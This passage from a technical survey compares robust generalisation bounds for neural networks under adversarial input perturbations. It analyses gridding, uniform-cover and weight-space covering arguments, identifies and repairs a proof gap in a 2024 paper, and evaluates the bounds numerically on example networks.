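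The appendix is right. Ledent and colleagues have a one-layer cover for matrices with bounded Frobenius norm, with entropy of the same form, but it controls only the error of each output separately. Errors of τ in each of m outputs can add up to an error vector of length τ√m, which the next layer can multiply by up to its spectral norm. A hidden layer therefore needs the (2,1) norm, or an extra factor of √m with the Frobenius norm. In the last layer, controlling each output separately is enough because the margin loss depends on the largest change in any one score.

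A comparison with the non-adversarial case leads to the same answer. Ledent and colleagues quote a 2018 bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro that has the same arrangement of Frobenius norms, multiplied by √m. If the bound in the main text of Mustafa and colleagues were correct, setting ε = 0 would remove that √m, up to logarithmic factors. This would be a considerable result about ordinary generalisation, and they do not claim it.

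The correction also changes how to read Mustafa and colleagues' comparison of their own √d·log m with the √(md) of Awasthi and colleagues' 2020 two-layer bound. Width appears explicitly only in the logarithm of the newer bound, but the (2,1) norm of a hidden layer can contain a factor of √m or more. Xiao and colleagues quote this bound with (2,1) norms in every layer, which is valid but stricter than necessary for the last layer.

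### Rotations and shears

Earlier generalisation bounds for attacked classifiers covered only additive perturbations, which are poorly suited to describing rotations. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change individual pixels from black to white, so an ℓ∞ ball that contains the rotated image may also contain every other image. The gridding lemma requires only a Lipschitz condition in the attack parameter, which is small for geometric attacks.

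Mustafa and colleagues consider a square greyscale image with d pixels, √d on each side. The attack parameter q is a 2 by 2 matrix. To find the new value of the pixel at position (u, v), the attack multiplies (u, v) by q, which gives a position in the original image, usually between pixels. It then takes a weighted average of the nearest original pixels (bilinear interpolation).

If no entry of q changes by more than t, the position changes by at most 2t√d in each coordinate. Each interpolation weight changes by at most twice the larger coordinate shift. Adding over the pixels shows that no new pixel value changes by more than

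4√d · ‖x‖₁ · t.

This estimate needs the interpolation. If the attack copied the nearest pixel instead, values would jump as q changed, and the lemma would not apply directly.

The remaining steps are the same as for additive attacks, except that the grid has four dimensions. In the final bound, d·ln(6ελn) becomes 4·ln(6βλ′n), where β limits the entries of q and λ′ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to q. The input dimension appears only inside the logarithm, through the √d and ‖x‖₁ in λ′.

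For a 32 by 32 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the estimate above is at most 131,072·t. If the loss changes by at most 500 per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image, as in the earlier example, λ′ is about 66 million. With β = 1 and n = 50,000, the square root of the grid term is still only about 11, compared with about 125 for an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 on the same image. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts would raise the number of parameters from four to six and change little else.

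The other √d needs more care. Mustafa and colleagues state that the transformed image is at most four times as long as the original. This holds for rotations and shears, which preserve area, so each original pixel contributes to only a few new ones. But their set Q contains every matrix with entries up to β, including some that enlarge a small part of the image. Enlarging by a factor of z spreads one original pixel over about z² new ones, which can multiply the image's length by about z. The theorem needs either a limit on enlargement or the true value of B̃ in place of the original length.

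### Other small sets of perturbations

The same calculation applies to any attack with few degrees of freedom. A k-dimensional set of perturbations contributes about √k, whatever the dimension of the input. If the attacker has a finite list of options, such as a fixed collection of image corruptions, the list can serve as the grid. It then contributes the square root of the logarithm of its length, and no Lipschitz condition is needed.

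A set can also be small in this sense without lying in a low-dimensional space. Suppose the attacker may change any ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to anything between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose the ten positions is about 65. With λ = 500 and τ = 1/50,000 as before, a grid on the ten new values adds about 181 to this logarithm. The square root of the total is about 16, compared with 217 for the ℓ∞ attack, even though the possible changes together span all 3,072 dimensions.

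Mustafa and colleagues suggest projecting inputs onto a low-dimensional set to reduce the bound's dependence on input dimension under additive attacks. If the projection is fixed before training, the lemma already gives this improvement, because one can treat the projected perturbations as the attack parameters and grid only those. If the network learns its projection, the relevant perturbations change with the weights, and one grid in the smaller space no longer works for every network. They conjecture that the smaller dimension should still determine the bound, but leave the question open.

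### Many classes, and other kinds of model

The method treats additional classes much as it treats additional perturbations. A linear classifier with K classes has one weight vector per class, and stacking these gives a single vector of length Kd. The score for class k is the inner product of this stacked vector with one that has x in its k-th block and zeros elsewhere. So K scores on T inputs become one linear function evaluated at KT inputs, and the entropy depends on K only through ln(KT).

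Mustafa and colleagues report that the bounds of Yin and colleagues grow with the number of classes K like K√K, and those of Khim and Loh like K. A thousand classes add only about 7 to ln T, which is already in the tens of thousands for an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 images. The bound can still depend more strongly on K through its norms. Ledent and colleagues point out that if every class has a weight vector of about the same length, the Frobenius norm of the last layer grows like √K. The dependence is logarithmic only if that norm stays bounded as K increases.

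The gridding lemma applies beyond neural networks. It turns any covering bound in the largest-error metric into a bound for the attacked class, provided the Lipschitz condition holds and the entropy grows slowly with the number of points. Kernel methods have suitable covers, and so do the convolutional networks that Ledent and colleagues study. They treat each combination of an example, an image patch and an output channel as a separate data point, so that a filter's norm counts once however many times the network applies the filter. The perturbations would add one more index to this enlarged sample.

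Later papers use parts of the argument separately. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) bounds the covering number of a regularised adversarial class by that of a class whose functions take in the whole perturbation set. The covers in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) hold at every point of the input space, so they apply to the adversarial loss without a grid.

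### Fast rates when the training loss is zero

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√n at best. Mustafa and colleagues also prove one that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the adversarial loss on the training set is zero. They call it the first fast rate for adversarial deep learning.

A single fixed network shows why this is possible. If it fails on a fraction p of new attacked inputs, the probability that it fails on none of n training examples is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With n = 50,000 and p = 0.0001, that probability is below 1%. Seeing no failures is therefore good evidence that the error rate is of order 1/n, which is much smaller than 1/√n, here about 0.0045.

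To extend this to a whole class, the proof needs a loss that is nearly flat where it is nearly zero. The ordinary margin loss has a corner at zero, so Mustafa and colleagues use a smooth version, 2t³ − 3t² + 1, where t is the margin divided by γ and lies between 0 and 1. For two score vectors u and v with the same label, this loss satisfies

|ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)| ≤ c · √(max(ℓ(u), ℓ(v))) · (largest difference between their scores),

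with c = 4√6/γ. The inequality for differences of maxima carries this property over to the adversarial loss.

Now consider only the networks whose average adversarial loss on the training set is at most r. If the scores of two of them differ by at most D at every example and every perturbation, squaring the inequality and averaging over the sample shows that

root-mean-square difference of their adversarial losses ≤ c·D·√(2r).

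When r is small, a coarse cover of the scores is therefore enough. If the scores have entropy R²/τ² on the enlarged sample, Dudley's integral gives this smaller class a complexity of order c·R·√r·ln(n)/√n. The critical value r* is the level of r at which the complexity equals r itself. Solving for it gives

r* of order c²·R²·(ln n)²/n.

A theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari from 2010 converts r* into a guarantee. Write r̂ for a network's adversarial training loss. With high probability, its expected adversarial loss is at most

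r̂ + 106r* + √(r̂·(8r* + small terms)) + small terms,

where the small terms are of order 1/n, up to logarithms. If r̂ = 0, the bound is of order r* and shrinks like 1/n. Otherwise the square root brings back the 1/√n rate for large n. The ResNet with 96% accuracy on attacked training images still failed on about 4% of them, so its r̂ would be at least 0.04.

Up to constants, r* is the square of the ordinary bound on the gap, so the fast rate helps only where the ordinary bound is below 1. Squaring also turns the grid's √d into d. The theorem also multiplies c²·R²·(ln n)²/n by a large constant, about 106·40², or roughly 170,000. With 50,000 training examples, 170,000/n is about 3.4, before multiplying by c², R² and (ln n)².

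## The uniform cover of 2024, and whether its proof goes through

By 2022 there were two bounds on the true adversarial loss of deep networks. One came from covering the weights and had an extra factor equal to the width. The other came from putting a grid on the perturbations and had an extra factor equal to the square root of the input dimension. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues set out to prove a bound with neither factor. They wanted to keep Maurey's lemma, whose entropy depends on the size of a weight matrix only through a logarithm, even though the attacked inputs change with the weights. Their theorem is correct, but their proof has a gap at the step that introduces the attacker. A small change closes the gap, and the corrected proof is a weight-space cover.

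### One set of matrices for every input

The 2017 construction covers the products WX for one fixed input matrix X, but under attack each network has its own X. Xiao and colleagues respond with what they call a uniform cover. Take the set of m by d matrices W whose absolute entries add up to at most a. A finite set C of matrices is a uniform cover at resolution τ if

for every such W and every X of size at most b, some W′ in C satisfies ‖WX − W′X‖_F ≤ τ.

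The set C has to be the same for every X. Their entropy lemma provides such a set with

ln |C| ≤ ⌈a²b²/τ²⌉ · ln(2dm),

which is the 2017 bound for a single X.

The uniform version requires nothing extra because the ℓ1 form of the 2017 proof already uses the same list of sparse matrices for every X. Each matrix in the list is a/k times a sum of k matrices of the form ±Eᵢⱼ, where Eᵢⱼ has a single 1 in row i and column j. For 2 by 2 matrices with a = 1 and k = 2, there are eight choices of ±Eᵢⱼ for each term, so the list contains at most 64 matrices. One of them has ½ in the top left corner and −½ in the bottom right.

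Uniform covers also simplify the step from one layer to a whole network. In the 2017 proof, the cover of the second layer depends on which member was chosen for the first. With uniform covers, one can fix a set Cᵢ for each layer at the start and consider every network whose i-th matrix is in Cᵢ. The layers' entropies still add, and the error passes through the layers as in the 2017 proof.

Xiao and colleagues compare an attacked network f with its stand-in f′ by evaluating both at the intermediate adversarial example, where their ordinary losses differ by at least as much as their adversarial losses do.

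The theorem, as Xiao and colleagues state it in the conference proceedings, allows any perturbation sets and any loss between 0 and 1 with bounded slope. For a slope of at most 1, and up to logarithmic factors, the robust generalisation gap is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

(B̃/√n) · s₁⋯s_L · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

where sᵢ and aᵢ limit the spectral norm and the entrywise ℓ1 norm of the i-th weight matrix. This is the first version of the 2017 bound, with the magnitude B̃ of the adversarial examples in place of the length B of the original inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with all pixel values equal to 0.5, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 increases the length by about 6%.

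Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalisation have nearly identical complexity. This goes further than the theorem, because two quantities can have nearly the same upper bound and still be far apart.

### The order of choices

The definition of a uniform cover fixes the set C in advance but lets the choice of W′ from C depend on X. This was harmless in 2017, when X was the training data, but it makes the argument circular under attack. The proof chooses the matrices of f′ by looking at the intermediate adversarial examples. Each of these is the worst input for either f or f′, so we cannot find it before we know f′. The worst input for f′ depends on all L of its matrices, so even choosing the first layer's matrix requires already having chosen the later ones.

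A linear function of two inputs shows that the definition alone cannot support the proof. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1. There is one training point, which the attacker may replace with (1, 0) or (0, 1) to maximise the output. Let C consist of the weight vectors (t, 0) and (0, t), with t on a fine grid from −1 to 1.

This C satisfies the definition for single inputs. Given w and x, let xⱼ be the coordinate of x with the larger absolute value. The output of w on x is between −|xⱼ| and |xⱼ|, so it equals t·xⱼ for some t between −1 and 1. A fine enough grid contains a t for which t·xⱼ is as close to that output as we like.

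Let w = (−½, −½). Its output is −½ at both points, so its worst-case output is also −½. Every member of C has output 0 at one of the two points, so its worst-case output is at least 0. Every member's worst-case output therefore differs from that of w by at least ½, however fine the grid.

Applying the proof to this example produces a cycle. The member (−½, 0) agrees with w at (1, 0), but the attacker then moves to (0, 1), where this member outputs 0. If we switch to the member that agrees with w at (0, 1), which is (0, −½), the attacker moves back to (1, 0).

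The same kind of failure occurs with a more common perturbation set. If the attacker can choose any point within Euclidean distance ½ of (1, 1), the worst-case output of w is about −0.65, but no member of C has a worst-case output below −0.5.

Xiao and colleagues construct a different set as their cover, but their theorem can be saved because that set has a stronger property than the definition requires. There does not seem to be a published correction. The proceedings contain a two-page extended abstract with no proof and a reference to the preprint for the full version. The preprint's listing shows only the original submission of 8 June 2024.

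### Choosing the stand-in before the attack

The following repair is not in the paper, but it is short. We apply Maurey's lemma to W itself instead of to WX, as in the earlier weight-space cover of an ℓ1 ball. Some selection of k signed positions then gives a matrix W′ with

‖W − W′‖_F ≤ a/√k.

No input appears in this step. If b bounds the spectral norm of X, then

‖WX − W′X‖_F ≤ ‖W − W′‖_F · b ≤ ab/√k

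for every such X at once. Taking k = a²b²/τ², rounded up, brings the error down to τ. The list of candidate matrices is the same as before and has the same size. Only the rule for choosing from it has changed, since we now look for the candidate closest to W instead of the one whose product with X is closest to WX. The attacker can then respond to both networks without affecting the choice. In the two-input example, the list for k = 2 contains (−½, −½) itself, which was missing from C.

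The repair requires some care about what b measures. In the 2017 lemma, b is the length of the longest row of X, where a row holds the values of one input coordinate across the sample. The spectral norm of X can be much larger. If all n training images are the same uniform grey image, each row has length 0.5·√n, but the spectral norm is √d times that, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10.

With the smaller b, we could not choose W′ first and keep the cover this small. Consider one neuron and one input whose coordinates are at most b in absolute value. The largest error over all such inputs is b·‖w − w′‖₁, so a cover that works for all of them must approximate every w in ℓ1 distance. By the volume comparison, it needs at least (ab/τ)^d members. For d = 3,072 and ab/τ = 10, its entropy is at least 7,070, whereas the entropy lemma would give an upper bound of about 870.

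The larger b does not weaken the final theorem. When Bartlett and colleagues combine the layers, they replace the length of the longest row with the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

### The theorem with its exponents

With the stand-ins chosen first, the swapping argument from the weight-space proof applies directly. If the i-th matrix of the stand-in is within δᵢ of the original, the two networks differ at any input the attacker can reach by at most

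B̃ · s₁⋯s_L · Σᵢ δᵢ/sᵢ.

We again let layer i account for a fraction θᵢ of the permitted error τ, so that δᵢ = θᵢτsᵢ/(B̃·s₁⋯s_L). By Maurey's lemma, layer i then has an entropy of about

4·(aᵢ/δᵢ)² · ln(2m²).

The factor 4 pays for replacing each sparse matrix by a nearby one that meets the spectral limit, and m is the largest layer size, including the input layer. The total is smallest when θᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). Apart from rounding, this gives

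ln N(τ) ≤ (4B̃²·ln(2m²)/τ²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )³,

where τ is measured as a root mean square over the sample. The bound in fact holds for the largest error at any input of length up to B̃, so it needs no grid on the perturbations.

The corresponding entropy bound in *Bridging the Gap*, Theorem 8, omits the square on the product of spectral limits and the cube on the sum, both of which the 2017 theorem correctly includes. Two simple cases show that both are needed. If we double the last layer's two limits, every output can double, so a cover that had resolution τ now has resolution 2τ. To restore resolution τ, an entropy that grows like 1/τ² must become four times as large, but without the square it would only double. For the sum, suppose that aᵢ = sᵢ in every layer. Each of the L layers is allowed error τ/L, which multiplies its entropy by L², so the total over all layers grows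 like L³. The sum equals L, so it has to be cubed.

The derivation in the appendix contains two smaller slips. One is a wrong index in the product that sets each layer's resolution. The other is B̃ in a place that needs √n·B̃, because n inputs of length B̃ form a matrix of Frobenius norm √n·B̃ when distances are sums over the sample instead of averages. None of these slips affects the main theorem, whose powers are the ones that the corrected entropy gives. Dudley's integral takes a square root, which turns the square into a first power and the cube into a power of 3/2. For a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the cut-off 1/√n gives, again apart from rounding,

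ARC ≤ 4/√n + (12·ln(n)·√(ln(2m²))/√n) · B̃ · s₁⋯s_L · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

For the multiclass margin loss, the second term is multiplied by 2/γ.

The repaired proof also allows the reference matrices Mᵢ of the 2017 bound, which do not appear in the 2024 theorem. With them, aᵢ can bound the ℓ1 norm of Wᵢ − Mᵢ rather than that of Wᵢ.

### A weight-space cover of a smaller set

After the repair, the uniform cover is a cover of the weights in Frobenius distance, although Xiao and colleagues state in the same paper that weight covers cannot use Maurey's lemma.

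Most of the repaired proof is also in the 2026 journal article by Xiao and colleagues. Its reduction to covers of the layers' weight sets works equally well with spectral and ℓ1 limits, and covering those sets with Maurey's lemma instead of the volume bound gives the 2024 theorem. The article does not make this connection or cite the 2024 paper, although Xiao and Sun co-wrote both.

So the explicit factor of width disappears because the theorem applies to a smaller set of weight matrices. An ℓ1 ball occupies very little of the space of matrices, and a short list of sparse matrices can approximate everything in it. If we enlarge the ball until it contains the dense matrices of an actual network, the bound depends on width again through aᵢ. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with orthogonal rows and entries all equal to ±1/32 has a spectral norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 32,768, which is 32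 times the width. In general, aᵢ/sᵢ can be as large as m^(3/2) for an m by m matrix.

The size of the cover for one layer shows the trade-off. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at a resolution of 1% of its spectral limit, the volume bound gives an entropy of about 5.7 million. Maurey's lemma gives a smaller value only if the ℓ1 limit is less than about six times the spectral limit. This range widens at coarser resolutions. At a third of the spectral limit, Maurey's lemma gives the smaller value until the ℓ1 limit reaches about 130 times the spectral limit.

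Both methods now cover the same objects, so a proof can combine them. The swapping argument works with any nearby stand-in for each weight matrix, however we found it. We can therefore use Maurey's lemma for layers that are sparse or close to a reference matrix, and the volume bound for dense layers. We can also switch within a layer, using Maurey's lemma for the coarse covers in Dudley's integral and the volume bound for the fine ones. The tree from 2017 would not have allowed this, because its covers approximate outputs on fixed data, with no guarantee for other inputs.

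### The (2,1) norm under attack

The 2024 theorem matches only the first, ℓ1 version of the 2017 bound. The final version of the 2017 bound limits (2,1) norms and is tighter for dense matrices. The orthogonal matrix above has a (2,1) norm of 1,024, so for a network built from such layers, the ℓ1 version is 32 times larger than the final one.

Xiao and colleagues could not use the (2,1) version because its cover depends on the data. Column j of the sparse matrices contains the factor 1/rⱼ, where rⱼ is the length of row j of X. If a pixel is nearly black in every training image, rⱼ is tiny and the cover's possible weights for that pixel are far apart. This is harmless on the training data, where a large error in the weight is multiplied by a tiny pixel value. But if an attacker brightens the pixel so that its row length rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the same error in the weight has 50 times the effect.

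For the first layer, one could remove this dependence by scaling with the largest row lengths the attacker can produce. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, row j has length at most rⱼ + ε√n, which is known before training. The list of sparse matrices would then be fixed, but the best choice from it would still depend on the attacked inputs, so the order of choices would again be circular.

Applying Maurey's lemma to W itself does not help here. A single neuron with d inputs and a (2,1) limit of a can have any weight vector in a Euclidean ball of radius a. If we choose the stand-in before the attack, and the attacked input may point in any direction, the stand-in must be within some Euclidean distance δ of the weight vector. By the volume comparison, the entropy is then at least d·ln(a/δ), so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For fixed data, the 2017 proof gives a bound of about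 (a/δ)²·ln(2d). With a/δ = 10, doubling d from 3,072 to 6,144 adds about 7,070 to the lower bound and about 70 to the 2017 bound.

Using (2,1) norms to bound the ℓ1 norms in the repaired theorem still gives a bound in terms of (2,1) norms, but with an extra factor of up to √m. The grid of Mustafa and colleagues also works with (2,1) norms in the hidden layers, with an extra factor of about √d.

Neither factor necessarily reflects the true complexity of the attacked class. For a linear classifier whose weights and attack are both bounded in Euclidean norm, any weight-space cover has entropy proportional to d, but the closed-form calculation bounds the complexity with no factor of d. A (2,1) bound with only logarithmic factors may therefore hold for deep networks under attack, but proving it would require a cover that approximates the worst-case losses without approximating the weights in every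 direction.

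## The bounds compared on the same network

The weight-space, perturbation-set and uniform bounds all apply to the true adversarial loss of a deep network, but each limits a different norm of the weights. A bound with no explicit factor of the width m can therefore be larger than one with that factor. We write the three bounds in one notation and evaluate them on the same network to see when this happens.

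### One notation for the three bounds

As before, sᵢ limits the spectral norm of layer i and γ is the required margin. Apart from small additive terms, each bound has the form

ARC ≤ constant · ( B̃·s₁⋯s_L / (γ√n) ) · F.

We call F the network factor. Let D be the number of weights, let uᵢ be the (2,1) limit of layer i divided by sᵢ, and let tᵢ be its entrywise ℓ1 limit divided by sᵢ. Then

weight-space: F = √(D·ln(3L)),

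perturbation-set: F = L·√(Σ uᵢ²) · √(ln(nV) + d·ln(6ελn)) · ln n,

uniform: F = (Σ tᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2) · √(ln(2m²)) · ln n.

Here λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and V is a polynomial in the widths, the norms and n. The weight-space formula is the spectral version. The Frobenius version in the 2026 journal article by Xiao and colleagues multiplies F by each layer's ratio of Frobenius limit to spectral limit. For the last layer in the perturbation-set bound, s_L limits the length of the longest row, and u_L is the Frobenius limit divided by s_L.

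| | Weight-space | Perturbation-set | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms limited | spectral (or Frobenius) | spectral and (2,1); row length and Frobenius in the last layer | spectral and entrywise ℓ1 |
| Width, norm ratios fixed | m | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Width, largest norm ratios | m | m | m^(3/2) |
| Input dimension | √(d × first-layer width) | √d | logarithmic |
| Depth, spectral limits of 1 | √(L·ln L) | L^(3/2) | L^(3/2) |
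| Sample size | 1/√n | (ln n)^(3/2)/√n | ln(n)/√n |
| Number of classes K | adds K × last hidden width to D | logarithmic, plus last-layer norm | logarithmic, plus last-layer norm |
| Attacks | any bounded set | any bounded set with Lipschitz attack parameters | any bounded set |

All three bounds also contain B̃, which can add a factor of √d under ℓ∞ attacks.

The number of classes can greatly affect the bounds through the last-layer norm. If each of K classes has a weight vector of length 1, the Frobenius norm in the perturbation-set bound is √K, but the (2,1) norm is K and the ℓ1 norm can reach K√m. Ledent and colleagues argue that the √K cannot be improved without worsening the dependence on n, because such an improvement would give good guarantees for classifiers trained on fewer examples than classes.

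### Width hidden in the norm ratios

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues state that the uniform bound grows with width m and input dimension d as O(ln(dm)). Mustafa and colleagues give √d·log m for the perturbation-set bound. Both hold the norms constant as m grows, which is a strong restriction. Under a (2,1) limit of 100, at most 100 neurons in a layer can have weight vectors of length 1, however wide the layer is. Under an ℓ1 limit of 100, the average absolute weight in a 1,024 by 1,024 layer must be less than 0.0001, and doubling both dimensions cuts the largest possible average to a quarter.

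For an m by m matrix with spectral norm s, the (2,1) ratio u is at most m. If the input is a unit vector along one row, that row's neuron outputs the row's length, so no row is longer than s, and the (2,1) norm is the sum of the m row lengths. Equality requires every row to have length s. On the unit input along one row, that row's neuron then outputs s, and all the other neurons must output zero because the whole output has length at most s. The rows are therefore orthogonal, and the matrices with the largest (2,1) ratio are exactly the multiples of orthogonal matrices.

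For the ℓ1 norm, the absolute entries of a row sum to at most √m times its length by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so t ≤ √m·u ≤ m^(3/2). A matrix reaches this limit only if its rows are orthogonal and its entries have equal absolute value. Such matrices, known as Hadamard matrices, exist whenever m is a power of two. They can be built by starting with the number 1 and repeatedly replacing the current matrix H with a larger one that has H and H on top and H and −H below. Ten doublings give a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of ±1 entries, and dividing it by 32 gives each row length 1.

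Random matrices come close to both limits. With independent Gaussian entries, u is about m/2 and t is about 0.4·m^(3/2), which is about 13,000 for m = 1,024. Doubling the width of such a layer multiplies t by 2.8 and raises the term √(ln(2m²)) in the uniform bound by 5%, so the uniform bound nearly triples. The weight-space bound only doubles, because it has an explicit factor of m.

### Three layers of width 1,024

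Consider a network with three square layers and m = d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32 by 32 greyscale image. All spectral limits are 1. We drop the common factor, the constants and the separate factor ln n, and count 20 per input dimension for the logarithms in the perturbation-set bound, or 20,480 in total. (With ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, this corresponds to a λ of about 50,000. A λ of 500 would lower the perturbation-set numbers by about 12%.)

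The remaining limits equal the norms of one of these matrices, used for all three layers:

- (a) A matrix with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its Frobenius, (2,1) and ℓ1 norms are all 1.
- (b) The identity matrix. Its Frobenius norm is 32, and its (2,1) and ℓ1 norms are 1,024.
- (c) The Hadamard matrix divided by 32, which is a dense orthogonal matrix. Its Frobenius norm is 32, its (2,1) norm is 1,024 and its ℓ1 norm is 32,768.

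The weight-space factor is √(3·1,024²·ln 9) ≈ 2,600 in every case. With equal ratios in all layers, the perturbation-set factor is 3·√3·√20,480·u ≈ 744u, and the uniform factor is 3^(3/2)·√(ln(2·1,024²))·t ≈ 19.8t.

| Network factor | (a) Single entry | (b) Identity | (c) Dense orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-space, spectral norms | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Weight-space, Frobenius norms | 2,600 | 86 million | 86 million |
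| Perturbation-set, (2,1) norm in every layer | 740 | 760,000 | 760,000 |
| Perturbation-set, Frobenius norm in the last layer | 740 | 620,000 | 620,000 |
| Uniform | 20 | 20,000 | 650,000 |
| 2017 bound, no attacker | 20 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The uniform bound is by far the smallest for very sparse weights, and the spectral weight-space bound is the smallest in the other two cases. Using Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms multiplies the weight-space bound by 32³ = 32,768 in (b) and (c).

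More generally, if the ratio of each norm to the spectral norm is the same in all three layers, the uniform bound is smaller than the weight-space bound when the ℓ1 norm is less than about 133 times the spectral norm. The perturbation-set bound is smaller than the weight-space bound only when the (2,1) norm is less than about 3.5 times the spectral norm. Greater depth favours the weight-space bound. With 30 layers instead of three, the uniform bound's threshold drops from about 133 to about 19. Xiao and colleagues mention the weight-space bound's weaker dependence on the depth L and call it an apparent trade-off between depth and width.

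The uniform bound compares better on larger images. With inputs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels and the same hidden layers, the factors for budget (a) become about 18,500 for the weight-space bound, 9,000 for the perturbation-set bound and 26 for the uniform bound.

The last row of the table uses the (2,1) version of the bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved for ordinary losses in 2017. A weight-space bound also covers ordinary losses, because the perturbation set can contain only the original input. For budgets (b) and (c), the weight-space bound is about eight times smaller than the 2017 bound, even with an attacker present. For dense weights, it is therefore possible to improve on the 2017 bound, which *Bridging the Gap* aimed to match.

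Another version of the weight-space theorem gives a smaller bound for the identity. It limits the sum of absolute weights entering each neuron, which is 1 in (a) and (b) and 32 in (c), and measures an input by its largest coordinate. For images with pixel values up to 1 and a length of about 17 under attack, this lowers the bound in (a) and (b) by a factor of about 16, as if F were 160. In (c), the product of the three limits is 32³, so the bound is about 2,000 times larger than the spectral version.

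Reference matrices also change the result for weights near the identity. Ledent and colleagues point out that norm-based bounds become negligible as the weights approach their initial values, and present this as an advantage over counting parameters. However, a weight-space cover can also use reference matrices. If every Wᵢ is within spectral distance η of a fixed matrix Mᵢ, the cover only has to fill a ball of radius η around Mᵢ. For small η, the network factor then falls to about L·η·√D, or roughly 50 for this network with η = 0.01. The uniform factor is about 6,500 if the budget for each Wᵢ − Mᵢ is 0.01 times that of matrix (c), and about 0.2 if it is 0.01 times that of matrix (a). Which bound is smaller therefore still depends on the type of matrix, but the relevant matrix is now Wᵢ − Mᵢ.

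### What the dropped factors do

The weight-space bound has no factor of ln n, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 examples. Restoring this factor and the constants derived earlier reduces the uniform bound's advantage in (a) from a factor of about 130 to about 15. Mustafa and colleagues leave the constant in the perturbation-set bound unspecified, so small differences involving that bound mean little.

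With inputs of length 17, a margin of 1 and n = 50,000, the full weight-space bound on the complexity is about 6,000, and the uniform bound in (a) is about 390. Both are far above ½, the largest value the complexity can take, so neither constrains the gap at this sample size.

The refined weight-space bound, which has the product of norms inside a logarithm, is about 250 for all three budgets, smaller than the uniform bound even in (a). The uniform bound would be smaller in (a) if 2B̃/γ were below about 20, for example because the inputs had smaller norms or the margin was larger. The uniform bound is therefore the best published bound for very sparse weights, but whether it is better than this refinement depends on the scale of the data.

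### Is the uniform bound strictly tighter than gridding?

Xiao and colleagues state that the uniform bound is always strictly tighter than the perturbation-set bound. They reduce the comparison to whether the ℓ1 norm of a weight matrix is smaller than its (2,1) norm times the grid factor. They conclude that it is, because the ℓ1 norm is at most √d times the (2,1) norm and the grid factor is at least of order √d.

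The example partly supports them. In (a) and (b), the uniform factor is about 37 times smaller than the perturbation-set factor. In (c), with (2,1) norms in every layer as Xiao and colleagues quote the bound, it is only 15% smaller. The two square roots cancel in this case, so the difference comes from the logarithmic terms, which are 20 per dimension for the grid and ln(2m²) ≈ 14.6 for the uniform bound. With the Frobenius norm in the last layer, which the covering lemma allows, the perturbation-set factor drops to 620,000 and becomes the smaller of the two. The difference is too small to mean much without the constants.

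The argument has a more basic problem in hidden layers. The ratio of a matrix's ℓ1 norm to its (2,1) norm can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs to that layer. The number of inputs is d in the first layer, but in later layers it is the width of the previous layer, which may be much larger than d.

Suppose the input has only 64 coordinates, as in an 8 by 8 image, the first layer has the norms of the first 64 columns of matrix (c), and the other two layers are as in (c). If we keep 20 per input dimension, the perturbation-set factor is about 160,000, even with (2,1) norms throughout, and the uniform factor is about 400,000. If we widen the hidden layers further with d fixed, the uniform factor grows like m^(3/2) and the perturbation-set factor like m, up to logarithms. The perturbation-set bound is therefore smaller for wide enough layers of this type, whatever the constants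 are.

A dense last layer with many classes gives another counterexample. Suppose the network again has 1,024 inputs, the first two layers have the budget of matrix (a), and the last layer has that of matrix (c), so that there are 1,024 classes. The last layer's ℓ1 norm is 32,768, but its Frobenius norm is 32. The uniform factor is about 125,000 and the perturbation-set factor is about 14,000. The weight-space factor is still 2,600, so gridding beats the uniform bound here but is not the best choice.

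The claim is therefore too strong as stated, but it is a reasonable guide for ℓ∞ attacks on networks that have few classes and hidden layers no wider than the input. In this setting, the uniform bound's advantage is large when the weights are sparse.

### Where gridding still has the advantage

Gridding gives the smallest of the three bounds only if the attack has few parameters and the (2,1) norms are small. Suppose each layer has the same norms as a matrix with one nonzero row, whose 1,024 entries all equal 1/32. The spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms are then all 1, and the ℓ1 norm is 32. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the perturbation-set factor is 740, slightly more than the uniform factor of about 630.

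If the attacker rotates or shears the image instead, the grid has only four dimensions. With 50,000 images and a margin of 1, the grid contributes about 130 to the logarithm, down from 20,480. The ln(nV) term, negligible before, adds about 30. The square root of the total is about 12.6, and the perturbation-set factor falls to about 65. The uniform and weight-space factors remain at 630 and 2,600 because their covers work for every input up to a given length, so a smaller set of attacks does not reduce them.

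(If we also required every matrix to have rank 1, the weight-space factor would fall to about 130. But a (2,1) limit of 1 also allows matrices of full rank with many short rows, so this would be a further restriction on the class.)

With budget (c), the same change of attack lowers the perturbation-set factor from 620,000 to about 56,000, which is well below the uniform factor of 650,000 but still far above the weight-space factor. Even with no attack, the perturbation-set factor would be about 27,000, because most of what remains comes from the (2,1) norms. A low-dimensional attack therefore helps gridding relative to the weight-space bound only when those norms are already small.

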